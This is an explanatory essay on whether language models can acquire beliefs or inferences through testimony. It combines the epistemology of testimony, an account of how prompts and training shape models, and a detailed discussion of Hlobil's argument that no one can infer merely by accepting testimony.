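# Whether AI systems can acquire beliefs or inferences by testimony

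## Testimony, belief and inference, and how a language model is told things

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone that something is true. Most of what people believe about history, medicine or the next town over comes from testimony, and philosophers have argued for centuries about when a listener may rely on it. A narrower question is what a listener can acquire through testimony. People now tell things to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so the question applies to these models as well as to human listeners.

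Suppose a colleague says "the bridge is closed". You trust her, so you believe her and drive home by the other road. Suppose instead she says "the river is above four metres, therefore the bridge is closed". You can believe what she says about the river. You can also accept the conclusion, believing that the bridge is closed because she said so. Or you can use the link as a premise, by taking from her words the rule that if the river is above four metres then the bridge is closed, and working out the closure from that rule and the river level. Your colleague, by contrast, made the inference when she saw how the river level supports the conclusion and drew the conclusion on that basis.

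The difference shows up next month, when the gauge reads 4.2 metres. You can conclude that the bridge is closed if you kept the rule, but if you only accepted her conclusion, you have no view about the bridge that day. If the gauge instead reads 3.9 metres and is rising, the rule doesn't apply yet, but someone who understands why the height matters would already be planning a detour. They would also drop the rule once the council raised the road.

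In *We Cannot Infer by Accepting Testimony*, the philosopher Ulf Hlobil argues that nobody can make an inference merely by accepting what a speaker says. Whether this is also true of a language model depends partly on what these terms mean and partly on how the model takes in information.

### Testimony, belief and inference

Testimony in this sense includes everyday statements as well as those made in court. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, a person who hears a statement p from someone else and accepts it has a testimonially based belief that p. The label describes where the belief came from. If you see a chair across the room, you have a perceptual belief; if you remember breakfast, you have a memory-based one; and if you conclude q from p and "p entails q", you have a deductive one. Many beliefs have more than one source, as when you hear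 that a bridge is closed and then see the barriers.

Philosophers disagree about what else testimony requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out an influential strict definition by C. A. J. Coady. Under it, a statement that p is testimony only if it is evidence for p, the speaker offers it as evidence and is competent to state p truly, and it bears on an unresolved question and addresses people who need evidence about it. Critics reply that a known crank who tells you that humans spontaneously combust all the time has still testified, just badly. Elizabeth Fricker drops nearly all the restrictions. Jennifer Lackey separates testimony for the speaker from testimony for the hearer, so a statement can be testimony for a hearer who reasonably takes it to convey information, whatever the speaker intended.

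The definition of testimony matters more for machines than for people. Someone who types "the bridge is closed" into a chat window is addressing the model. A reporter who wrote about the bridge in 2015 was addressing the town and did not know that a model would later train on the story. Read strictly, Coady's definition excludes the story as testimony to the model, while Fricker's includes it. A loose definition, which counts anything someone tells others in speech or writing and offers as true, is more useful for comparing the two cases.

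The Stanford encyclopedia's earlier entry under the same title, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), contrasts testimony with argument. Someone who argues gives you her reasons, while a stranger who directs you to a petrol station doesn't, and you don't expect her to explain how she knows. A stated inference, "P; therefore Q", has the grammar of an argument, but a listener can also treat it as testimony by taking P and Q on trust as two bare assertions.

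*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a popular definition of belief by Robert Stalnaker. Roughly, you believe P if you tend to act in ways that would get you what you want if P and your other beliefs were true. For example, if you want to get home and believe the bridge is closed, you will tend to take another road. The definition doesn't specify where the tendency comes from, so you can acquire the belief from a colleague's word as well as by seeing the barriers. Testimony is more contentious as a justification for some beliefs than for others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend's word can clearly justify you in believing that a taco truck is open, but it is far less clear that it can justify you in believing that the mural on the truck is beautiful. Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle goes further and requires first-hand experience for aesthetic judgement.

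Inference is drawing a conclusion from premises oneself. Hlobil restricts the word to conscious reasoning by a person and leaves out unconscious information processing.

### Whether a speaker's word needs support

Reductionists hold that to be justified in believing your colleague about the bridge, you need positive reasons to think her reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. The view goes back to David Hume, who held that we trust reports because we have observed that they usually match the facts. On this view, your belief is supported by perception, memory and inference. You heard her say it, you recall that she has been right about roads before, and you conclude that she is probably right now. Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists want evidence about this speaker on this occasion. Requiring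 positive reasons guards against gullibility, since otherwise you could justifiably believe any blogger you had no particular reason to doubt. The global version is hard to satisfy because nobody has time to check a decent sample of the world's testimony first-hand, and checking one person's word against another's still relies on testimony. The local version has trouble explaining why three-year-olds seem justified in believing their parents long before they could assemble a track record, and why a traveller seems justified in believing a stranger's directions to the hotel.

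Anti-reductionists hold that you may believe what someone tells you unless you have good reason to think it false or unreliable. Thomas Reid, the classic source for this view, pointed out that if trust grew out of experience, it ought to be weakest in childhood, when in fact it is strongest. He thought that people are naturally disposed to believe what others tell them, which makes testimony a basic source of justification, like perception. The standard objection is that this view permits gullibility. Lackey imagines that aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no reason to doubt the report or to trust it, and believing it seems irrational to Lackey. Some anti-reductionists don't share that intuition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers now defend Hume's position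 in full, and there are compromises, such as requiring adults but not small children to have positive reasons for believing testimony.

Hlobil says in a footnote that his argument doesn't depend on whether reductionism is true. That seems right, because reductionists and their opponents disagree about what justifies a belief that comes from testimony, while he is asking whether an inference can come from testimony at all. Rudy Hiller argues that even ordinary testimony-based beliefs are inferential. If so, you did infer something when your colleague spoke. That inference could be confused with hers, but it started from the facts that she said it and is reliable, while hers started from facts about the river.

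### How a language model works

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, describes the mechanism. The system breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. Successive layers of computation then revise those lists. In each layer, a step called self-attention lets the list for one token draw on the lists for earlier tokens, so that "bank" can end up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The model uses the output of the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "The river is above four metres, therefore the bridge is", it might give "closed" a high probability and "open" a low one. The system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, producing long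 answers one token at a time.

The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine how it does this computation, and they are set by training. In the first phase, developers feed the model the opening of some existing text, compare its prediction with the word that came next, and adjust the weights slightly to make that word more probable. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text. In a second phase, fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. After that, the weights stay fixed while the model answers, but its activations change. Activations are temporary numbers that the model computes from the particular text it is given.

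A language model is told things through its prompt, which can include instructions, documents, questions and the conversation so far. Many current models also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token is added to the text that the model predicts from, so a chain of thought affects the final answer through the same mechanism as text a user typed. A user can therefore put another author's reasoning into the input, and the model will process it in the same way as its own.

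The single word "closed" doesn't show whether a model infers anything. The model may rank that word highest because the training text contained nearly the same sentence a hundred times, or because the model has some internal link between river levels and flooded roads.

### Two ways to tell a model something

*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) starts from the problem of whether people can learn from an AI's testimony, which is a different question from whether an AI can learn from theirs.

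The easy way to tell a language model something is to put it in the prompt. If a user types "the bridge is closed" and asks for directions, the model will probably route them around it. But the message doesn't change the model's weights, so in a new conversation the model has no information about the closure unless the software has saved the message and added it to the new prompt. A human listener, by contrast, doesn't need a colleague to repeat the news in every conversation.

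The other way to tell a model something is through training. Training on a thousand documents about the closure changes the model's weights, so every later conversation starts from a model already adjusted to those documents. But training directly rewards predicting the documents' words, so anything like a belief about the bridge would have to be a by-product.

The by-product can be messy. The project page DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* summarises work by Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson, who describe the views that a model picks up in its first training phase as resting on "hearsay" only. They traced contradictions in their models' answers to a known puzzle about adding up opinions, the discursive dilemma. Take three authors:

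| | The river is above four metres | If it is, the bridge is closed | The bridge is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Author 2 | yes | no | no |
| Author 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A model trained on text by consistent authors can still end up with P, "if P then Q", and not-Q if it absorbs the majority view on each sentence. Betz and Richardson had their models write down their views and what follows from them, then trained the models on the resulting text. This removed many of the contradictions, but not all. They also found that a newly acquired belief spread properly through the rest of a model's views only after this self-training. Their models were of an earlier generation, so the result doesn't establish a limit on current ones, but it does show that a model can learn a claim in training without learning its consequences.

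A prompt and a training run may also give beliefs to different things. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, distinguish the model, which is a set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights plus a particular prompt text. They had two models write five separate chains of thought about each case in a set, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each chain. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which chain of thought preceded the question. So two instances of one model can give different probabilities for the same case simply because they happened to reason differently. Still, answers from one instance usually helped to predict another's, as you'd expect if much of what they share is in the weights.

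### Whether a model has beliefs at all

If a language model can't believe anything, nobody can give it a belief by telling it something, and half the comparison with people fails. Philosophers and computer scientists are far from agreeing on whether language models can have beliefs.

One approach is to look inside the model for states that track how things are and guide what it writes. Goldstein and Levinstein rely on an experiment with the board game Othello, in which researchers trained a model only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a separate program, a probe, to guess what was on each of the 64 squares from the model's activations alone. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein also give evidence that changing such internal states changes what models output, which matters because a state could carry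 information that the model never uses. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether the models have full beliefs, because nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act.

On this approach, a model acquires the belief that the bridge is closed when it forms an internal state that represents the closure and steers its output. But when a prompt asserts the closure, a probe might detect a state that represents only that the text contains this assertion. A careful experimenter would therefore vary the speaker and check whether the state differs when a known liar makes the claim.

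Another family of views puts belief in the pattern of behaviour and doesn't much care about the machinery. Stalnaker's definition belongs here. So does interpretationism, on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires would make its actions predictable as those of a rational agent. Smolin and Wilder turned this into a test. They took 500 cases in each of three areas (whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is the werewolf, how a social science experiment came out) and put 16 different questions about each case to nine models. Some questions asked for a probability, some for a decision, some for a bet. They then assumed that a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision j the assumed relation was

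logit Pr(yes on j) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). The formula is deliberately rigid. A higher z always makes a "yes" more likely, and α_j and β_j only set where the model switches from no to yes, and how sharply. If a model's answers were a jumble, no choice of z would predict them.

For the most capable models, z predicted the answers well. After estimating z from one group of answers, the researchers could rank the cases correctly on a held-out answer about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models, whose answers also shifted with the wording. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above one third, but weak models often required a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet. This effect largely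 disappeared in the strongest models.

On this view, a model that is told the bridge is closed has acquired a belief if the information affects its relevant answers and decisions generally, rather than just one answer. It should say that the bridge is closed, send the delivery van by another route, and turn down a bet that the bridge is open, at odds that roughly fit the probability it states.

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) formalises two standards for when a model believes a claim, p. Under the weak standard, the model believes p if it gives p high confidence relative to the alternatives. Under the strong standard, it must also believe everything that follows from p and nothing that contradicts it. No human meets the strong standard. But if it were relaxed to cover only the relevant consequences, a listener couldn't fully acquire a belief from a speaker without doing at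 least some of the inferring itself.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers tries to avoid the argument about real belief by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing belief. He attributes them to a conversation thread rather than to the model itself. If he is right, a sentence in a prompt is the ordinary way to change a quasi-belief, while training changes the starting point for every thread.

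Others think that models only imitate believers. Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" make people see these systems as more human-like than they are, and urged writers to keep reminding themselves how the systems work. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talk with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. On this view, telling a model that the bridge is closed makes it continue the text as a person who had heard about the bridge would, but gives nobody a belief. A variant of this view concerns the character that a model plays. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends treating such characters as if they had beliefs that persist through a conversation, rather than as mere illusions. The character could then acquire the belief about the bridge even if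 the model didn't.

Shanahan was writing about the models of late 2022. Smolin and Wilder's results remove one reason for his caution, that a model's answers are too unstable to be worth calling beliefs, but they don't refute him. A perfect imitation of a consistent believer would pass their test, and Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything.

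In practice, the imitation view raises the most problems for information given in prompts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. If a user tells a model that a bridge is closed, the model may update on the user's word or may go along with the statement as part of a story. It will suggest another route in both cases, so its answer doesn't show whether it believed the user.

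## The argument that no one can infer by accepting testimony

You can take your colleague's word for both the river level and the bridge closure even if you don't know what one has to do with the other. Hlobil claims that your trust can't also make you infer the closure from the river level. This is a claim about what is possible, so it would rule out bad inferences of this sort as well as good ones.

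### What the thesis excludes

Some apparent counterexamples are compatible with the thesis. You can take the river level on trust and use it as a premise in your own reasoning. You can also learn to make your colleague's inference if she explains it, for instance by telling you that the approach road floods at four metres. Hlobil therefore sets three conditions that a listener would have to meet to infer Q from P by merely accepting testimony:

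1. With the beliefs she already has, the listener couldn't make the inference without accepting the testimony.
2. She doesn't use the content of the testimony as an extra premise in addition to P.
3. The testimony doesn't work by helping her to understand something for herself.

The first condition excludes a flood engineer who would have drawn the conclusion anyway. The second requires the listener and the speaker to make the same inference, not merely to reach the same conclusion. The third excludes a listener who remembers last winter's flood because of the remark and then works out the closure on her own.

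Beliefs that come from testimony usually meet the corresponding conditions. When your colleague says only that the bridge is closed and you believe her, you wouldn't have believed it without her, you believe exactly what she believes, and you didn't think the matter through. So the conditions are no stricter for inference than for belief, but they are very hard for an inference to meet. If making an inference requires seeing how the premises support the conclusion, then any testimony that leads you to make one must also lead you to see this, which violates the third condition. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether inference requires this, and several philosophers think it doesn't.

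One of Hlobil's arguments for the thesis is that denying it leads to absurdity. If accepting a stated inference were enough to make it, anyone could carry out the reasoning of mathematicians like Kurt Gödel and Srinivasa Ramanujan just by accepting it. He also gives a more modest example from jazz, in which someone tells you that the last two chords were an A minor 7♭5 and a D7, so the next must be a G major 7. If you don't understand how such chord sequences resolve, you can believe all of this and still be unable to make the inference.

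### The weather example

Hlobil's main example needs only logic. A speaker says that it will neither snow nor rain, that if it doesn't snow it will be sunny unless it rains, and that it will therefore be sunny. Write s for snow, r for rain and u for sun, with ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then". The inference is:

Premise 1: ¬s ∧ ¬r

Premise 2: ¬s → (¬r → u)

Conclusion: u

The conclusion follows. Premise 1 includes ¬s, which together with premise 2 gives ¬r → u. Premise 1 also includes ¬r, which then gives u. A quicker way is to use exportation to rewrite premise 2 as (¬s ∧ ¬r) → u, since premise 1 is the "if" part of that conditional. Suppose the speaker sees all this at a glance, while the listener understands each sentence but doesn't see that the conclusion follows.

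The listener's easiest option is to accept the conclusion, u. He then believes u because the speaker said it, and he would believe it just as firmly if he had missed the premises.

With a little more effort, he can use the link as a premise. The speaker has implied that the premises guarantee the conclusion, so the listener can take this on trust:

Premise 3: [(¬s ∧ ¬r) ∧ (¬s → (¬r → u))] → u

He can infer u from premises 1, 2 and 3 by modus ponens, the rule that leads from P and "if P then Q" to Q. This is a real inference, but it has three premises and the speaker's had two, so it is a different inference and fails the second condition. It is also odd that he needs premise 3, since it is a truth of logic and holds whatever the weather. The weather listener lacks no fact about the weather and still can't make the speaker's inference, whereas in the case of the bridge you might think that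 you only lacked a fact about local roads.

To make the inference, he has to see for himself how the first two premises lead to u. If he does, he can probably reason the same way about another subject. For example, if he is told that it is neither Monday nor Tuesday, and that if it isn't Monday the shop is open unless it's Tuesday, he can conclude that the shop is open. Premise 3 doesn't help him do this, because it is about snow and rain. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes this generality in a simpler case. Someone who can infer that the streets are wet, from the fact that it rained and the fact that rain makes them wet, can use the same pattern to reason about exotic space-times without knowing much about them. If the speaker turns out to be hopeless at logic, a listener who relied on premise 3 should give it up and stop relying on it for u, whereas someone who saw the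 connection can still infer u from the first two premises.

Even with premise 3, the listener still has to infer u from three premises. If he can't see how to do that either, the speaker could vouch for a fourth premise, "if premises 1, 2 and 3 are true, then u", but the listener would still have to infer u, now from four premises. The problem goes back to a short piece that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Blake-Turner (2020), in *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference*, presents it as a problem for any theory on which a reasoner must first represent her premises as supporting her conclusion. If that representation always counts as another premise, each inference requires a further representation, without end.

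Carroll's regress shows that a speaker can give a listener any number of premises, but at some point the listener has to draw a conclusion from them without help. Most people need nothing beyond premise 3, because they can already do modus ponens. A listener who can do modus ponens and has a trustworthy source can reach any conclusion the source can, while making almost none of the source's inferences.

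### Theorems and proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Most people who believe it have never followed a proof, and believe it because they have heard that Andrew Wiles proved it. Boghossian imagines somebody who claims to infer the theorem directly from the Peano axioms, which are basic assumptions about whole numbers, with no steps in between and no knowledge of Wiles's work. He thinks that if an ordinary person said this, the leap wouldn't be an inference at all, not even a rash one.

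If a mathematician assures this person that the theorem follows from the axioms, he gains much better grounds for believing it, but those grounds concern the mathematician's reliability. To reason from the axioms to the theorem, he has to use her assurance as an extra premise, just as the weather listener used premise 3.

Unlike an assurance, a written proof can convince a competent reader of each step without her having to trust the author. She then makes the author's inferences as well as believing the conclusion. This is compatible with Hlobil's thesis, since she has understood the steps for herself. But a reader who skims the same proof and believes the theorem because a good journal published it has only accepted the conclusion. You can't tell from the text alone which of these a reader has done.

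Hlobil (2019), in *Inferring by Attaching Force*, adds a case in which even an expert cannot make the inferential step. The mathematician Godfrey Hardy visited Ramanujan in hospital and mentioned that his cab had a dull number, 1729. Ramanujan replied that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Suppose Ramanujan inferred this in one step from the premise that the cab's number was 1729. Hardy can take Ramanujan's word that the premise supports the conclusion, but he is then reasoning from two premises, whereas Ramanujan used one.

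Ramanujan may also have used a second premise, something he already knew about 1729. Hlobil replies that Ramanujan could hardly have come to believe that premise except by supposing that a number is 1729 and inferring the rest, in which case he didn't need the premise. This seems less convincing than the weather example, since a mathematician could have learned the fact years earlier and remembered it. But the argument doesn't depend on Ramanujan's actual psychology, and Hlobil says he is idealising.

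Hlobil thinks it is conceptually impossible for any creature, not just a human, to infer merely by accepting testimony. He argues for this by describing students who are learning mathematical induction. In a proof by induction, you show that a claim holds for the first number and that whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next, and you conclude that it holds for all of them. Students can often follow this procedure before they understand why it works. A creature like the students at that stage wouldn't be reasoning by induction, and one like the students after they understand wouldn't be merely accepting testimony. It's hard to say what a third sort of creature would be like.

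If this is right, the thesis applies to anything that makes inferences, human or not. But the argument works only if a student who follows the recipe correctly isn't yet reasoning by induction. That is plausible for induction, where teachers can explain what the student is missing, but harder to judge for modus ponens. Hlobil accepts that some ways of reasoning are so basic that any explanation of them would have to use them, but insists they still require understanding.

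### Four objections and Hlobil's replies

Inferring is something you do, and nobody else can do it for you, but that doesn't explain why testimony can't lead you to infer. Hlobil points out that judging is also something you do, and your colleague's word is enough to get you to judge that the bridge is closed.

A second objection is that testimony may not set up the right kind of causal connection between beliefs. In an inference, your belief in the premises has to cause your belief in the conclusion in the right way. Boghossian borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga. You see Aline and believe that you see her, this makes you drop your coffee, the coffee stains your shirt, and you come to believe that your shirt is stained. The first belief helped to cause the second, but you didn't infer the second from the first. Hlobil replies that explanations can sometimes set up the right connection,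 and explanations also consist of things that people tell you. The obvious reason for the difference is that an explanation lets you see how the premises and conclusion are connected, but this raises the question of why accepting testimony can't do that too.

Ram Neta's theory of inference suggests another objection. For Neta, to infer Q from P is roughly to judge that P and Q are true and that your belief in P justifies your belief in Q. This is partly a judgement about what your own beliefs rest on. You are usually the best authority on that, so perhaps you should never take anyone else's word for it. Hlobil replies that this would show only that inferring on someone's word is unreasonable, whereas he is asking why it is impossible. In *Inferring by Attaching Force*, he also doubts that you are always the best authority. If you have forgotten your original evidence for a belief, an epistemologist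 may have a better idea than you do of what justifies it.

The last objection is that the listener can use modus ponens. A speaker who says "P; therefore Q" conveys P, Q and "if P then Q". A listener who accepts all this can infer Q from P and the conditional, and perhaps that is all the speaker did. Hlobil makes two replies. First, "it's a bird, so it can fly" seems to express an inference with one premise, but on this proposal it would have two. Second, even if every stated inference were a case of modus ponens, a listener who couldn't see how modus ponens works wouldn't learn to do it by accepting testimony.

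The second reply is better. Anyone who thinks that everyday inferences rely on unspoken premises will say that the bird inference has two premises. But Carroll's regress shows that adding the conditional always leaves the listener with an inference to make, and the objection depends on the assumption that the listener can make it. Hlobil admits that it is hard to imagine someone who understands "if" but can't reason by modus ponens, so the case is difficult to test.

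### What the listener is missing

Because an explanation can sometimes enable the weather listener to make the inference, Hlobil concludes that the listener was missing something cognitive, a kind of seeing or understanding. Many philosophers already believed for other reasons that inference requires something like this. Boghossian gave the idea its current name, the Taking Condition: to infer, you must take your premises to support your conclusion and draw the conclusion because you take them to support it.

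Boghossian gives the example of a depressed man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is a great deal of suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but the man doesn't infer the second from the first. According to Boghossian, this is because the man doesn't take his own fun to support any conclusion about suffering.

The Taking Condition gives a natural explanation of the weather case: the listener can't infer u because he doesn't take the premises to support it. But suppose the speaker truthfully adds, "and those premises support that conclusion", and the listener believes her. He still can't make the inference. So philosophers who accept the condition have to say what a taking is and why this extra sentence doesn't provide one.

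One answer is that taking something as evidence is a belief. Valaris gives a reason to think so in *What Reasoning Might Be*. In the example, Tom believes that certain spots on a person's face are a demon's mark and that the person will soon die. He sees the spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will die soon. The spots are in fact a symptom of advanced disease, so they are evidence that Bob is dying. Tom's conclusion is still unjustified, because he had no good reason to take the spots as evidence. Taking something as evidence must therefore be something that can be justified or unjustified, as beliefs can. A mere impression that the spots mean death isn't the kind of thing that can be justified.

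People acquire beliefs from testimony all the time, and Hlobil argues from this that a taking isn't a belief. If it were, a listener who lacked only the taking could get it from testimony and make the inference in a single step, which listeners can't do. Someone who thinks takings are beliefs could reply that the listener must have lacked something else too, such as the right disposition to move from P to Q. In response, Hlobil imagines neuroscientists giving Hardy whatever disposition is missing at the very moment when Ramanujan tells him that 1729 has its special property. Hlobil finds it no more plausible that Hardy would then be making Ramanujan's inference than that he could make it without the neuroscientists.

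The example of the neuroscientists also bears on philosophers who think that inferring doesn't require taking the premises to support the conclusion. Hlobil argues that these sceptics must say that the listener lacks some causal connection, and that testimony can't produce it. If they say that the laws of nature prevent this, then the thesis that no one can infer by accepting testimony becomes a contingent fact, and he has argued that it is a conceptual truth. If they say that it is conceptually impossible for testimony to produce the connection, they have to explain why, since we can coherently imagine a sentence having any causal effect on the person who hears it. This argument should persuade only people who already agree that the thesis is a conceptual truth. A sceptic could accept that a sentence that rewired Hardy's brain in the right way would leave him able to infer, and deny that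 this is any stranger than the rewiring.

The remaining view is that a taking is an intuition, meaning that something seems true to you. For example, it can seem to you that there must be more whole numbers than even numbers, even after you have learned that there aren't. You can't acquire such a seeming merely by accepting what someone says. So if inference requires that the premises seem to you to support the conclusion, it requires something you can't get from testimony. Hlobil considers this explanation simpler than any the other two views can offer, though he doesn't claim that it settles the debate.

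### Why Hlobil rejects the intuition view, and what he proposes instead

In *Inferring by Attaching Force*, Hlobil argues that takings aren't intuitions either. This is consistent with the testimony paper, which compared the intuition view with only two rivals and on a single point. He now adds a second requirement, that takings must explain why inferences like the following are irrational. Suppose you infer from the height of the river that the bridge is closed, while believing that the height of the river has no bearing on whether it is closed. This would be irrational, and you would feel the conflict if you were aware of both the inference and the belief. It would be just as bad to infer the closure while suspending judgement on whether the river level supports it.

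A taking can't be only an intuition, because you can have an intuition and reject it without being irrational. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length seem unequal. If you know about the illusion, you can rationally believe that they are equal even though one still looks longer. If a taking were only a seeming that the river level supports the closure, you could reject that seeming and still make the inference without being irrational.

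So a taking must be something you can't get from testimony, like an intuition, and something that commits you, like a belief. Hlobil considers combining the two, so that inference would require a belief, based on an intuition, that the premises support the conclusion. He rejects this because it would be hard to explain why inference should have such a complicated requirement. That is a reason to prefer a simpler account if there is one, but it doesn't show that the combined view is false.

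Hlobil's own proposal begins with judgement. When you judge that the bridge is closed, you do more than entertain the idea. Following Gottlob Frege, Hlobil says that you also attach a force to it. Attaching this "doxastic force" to P is how you take P to be true, and it isn't a further belief that P is true. He treats inference the same way. An argument, in his sense, is a pair consisting of a set of premises and a conclusion, ⟨{P₁, …, Pₙ}, Q⟩. To infer is to attach "inferential force" to such a pair, which is the same as taking the premises to support the conclusion.

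Inferential force also constrains your beliefs. According to Hlobil, it is impossible, not just unreasonable, to believe all the premises, attach inferential force to the argument, and fail to believe the conclusion. You can believe that P is true and that Q follows from it without believing Q, but then you haven't inferred Q.

This gives Hlobil an answer to Carroll. Accounts that lead to a regress require a justified taking before you can justifiably infer. For Hlobil, the taking and the inference are the same act, so only the premises have to be in place beforehand. He explains the testimony thesis by saying that accepting testimony means coming to believe a proposition that someone has asserted, whereas inferential force is a way of relating to a whole argument. The speaker therefore can't assert it, and the listener can't acquire it by believing something.

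This explanation seems to skip a step. When your colleague judges that the bridge is closed and says so, you attach doxastic force to the same content because she did. When she says "therefore", she expresses the inferential force that she attaches to an argument. It is unclear why you couldn't attach inferential force to that argument because she did. Hlobil can reply that accepting testimony is, by definition, believing propositions. But then only the definition rules out inferring by testimony, and the parallel with judgement, which is the account's main attraction, makes it more puzzling that you can copy one force and not the other. Blake-Turner finds the notion of attaching inferential force "somewhat obscure", and that obscurity weakens the account here.

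Boghossian also holds that a taking is neither a belief nor an intuition. He compares inferring to following a rule. Normally, though, you follow a rule by noticing that it applies and concluding that you must do what it requires, which is itself an inference. He avoids the regress by treating rule-following as something that philosophers can't analyse any further, but this doesn't explain why you can't follow a rule of inference on someone else's authority.

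### Theories that weaken or drop the Taking Condition

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, reject the taking condition altogether. They reply to an earlier argument by Hlobil, which starts from the oddness of inferring Q from P while judging that P doesn't support Q. They don't discuss his argument from testimony, which he published later, but their objections affect how much that argument can support. They doubt that children and animals have a concept of support, although both seem to reason. They also ask how a taking could be rational without resting on an earlier inference, and how it could lead you to the conclusion without becoming another premise.

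Boghossian says that nobody can leap from the Peano axioms to Fermat's Last Theorem because nobody can directly take the axioms to support it. McHugh and Way suggest instead that there are limits to how irrational people can be, and that any rule permitting such a leap would be highly irrational for thinkers like us to follow. This explains why somebody without help can't make the leap, but it works less well for Hardy, who has it on Ramanujan's excellent authority that the step is safe. Hardy wouldn't be irrational to believe what Ramanujan told him, yet he still can't make Ramanujan's inference. The testimony cases therefore give defenders of takings evidence that the Fermat case alone doesn't.

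McHugh and Way agree with Hlobil that inferring Q from P commits you to P's supporting Q, in the sense that it would be irrational to make the inference while doubting the support. When Hlobil first argues that inference involves taking P to support Q, he means little more than this by "taking": you take something to be so if it would be irrational by your own lights to reject it or suspend judgement on it. They disagree about what explains the commitment. McHugh and Way compare it with believing P while believing that there is no reason to believe P. That is also irrational, but the explanation can't be that every belief comes with a second belief that there is reason for it, because the second would need a third, and so on.

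According to Hlobil, the philosopher Koziolek holds that a successful self-conscious inference causes you to know that you are making it, so your awareness of the support results from the inference rather than producing it. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber similarly hold that people usually find their reasons good after they have moved to the conclusion. If the taking comes after the inference, its absence can't explain why a listener fails to infer. Hlobil challenges these philosophers and the sceptics to say why an explanation can enable you to make an inference when testimony can't, but admits that he has no decisive argument that they will fail. He mentions a referee's suggestion that an explanation can give the listener an inferential ability they lack, while testimony can't.

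That suggestion is more promising than he allows. A good explanation often breaks a hard inference into easy ones. If you show the weather listener that ¬s follows from premise 1, that ¬r → u follows from ¬s and premise 2, and that u then follows from ¬r, he can take each step with abilities he already has. A proof does the same for a theorem. Someone told only that the premises support the conclusion gets no smaller steps to take. A sceptic can therefore explain much of the contrast between explanation and testimony without mentioning takings. It's less clear that this covers explanations that teach a new way of reasoning, such as induction.

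Blake-Turner accepts that inferences involve takings and denies only that the takings come first. On his account, your belief in the premises causes your belief in the conclusion, and by making that move you commit yourself to the premises supporting the conclusion. He compares this to the way saying "I promise to deliver the message" puts you under an obligation you needn't already have had. Since no taking comes before the inference, none can become an extra premise, and Carroll's regress doesn't start.

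Blake-Turner says that you can take premises to support a conclusion without inferring anything, for instance by judging that they do. The weather listener can reach that judgement by testimony, but it isn't an inference, just as believing that a promise would be a good idea isn't a promise. However, the account doesn't obviously exclude a listener who moves from P to Q and commits herself to that move solely because she trusts the speaker, in the way that people make promises on other people's advice. If that counts as an inference, Hlobil's thesis is false. If it doesn't, inferring takes more than a move from premises to conclusion together with a commitment, and Hlobil would say that it takes understanding.

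Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, departs furthest from this demand for understanding. She holds that inferring is a distinctive way of responding to information, and that it doesn't require you to represent the information as supporting anything. For example, you might watch a clerk at the post office and be struck by the thought that she is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her face and how she handles the parcels, but you couldn't say so. Siegel counts this as an inference because how well founded your conclusion is depends on what you responded to and how.

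Siegel also gives an example in which someone explains to you why they think the apricots on a tree are ripe, which is that apricots ripen when they are pale orange and these are pale orange. You respond by believing that they are ripe. Siegel distinguishes that belief from the route by which you reached it. You may have taken both facts about the apricots on trust and drawn the conclusion yourself, which Hlobil allows, or you may have believed the conclusion because the speaker did. Your belief would be the same either way, and if people can infer without knowing what they are responding to, you might not be able to tell which you had done.

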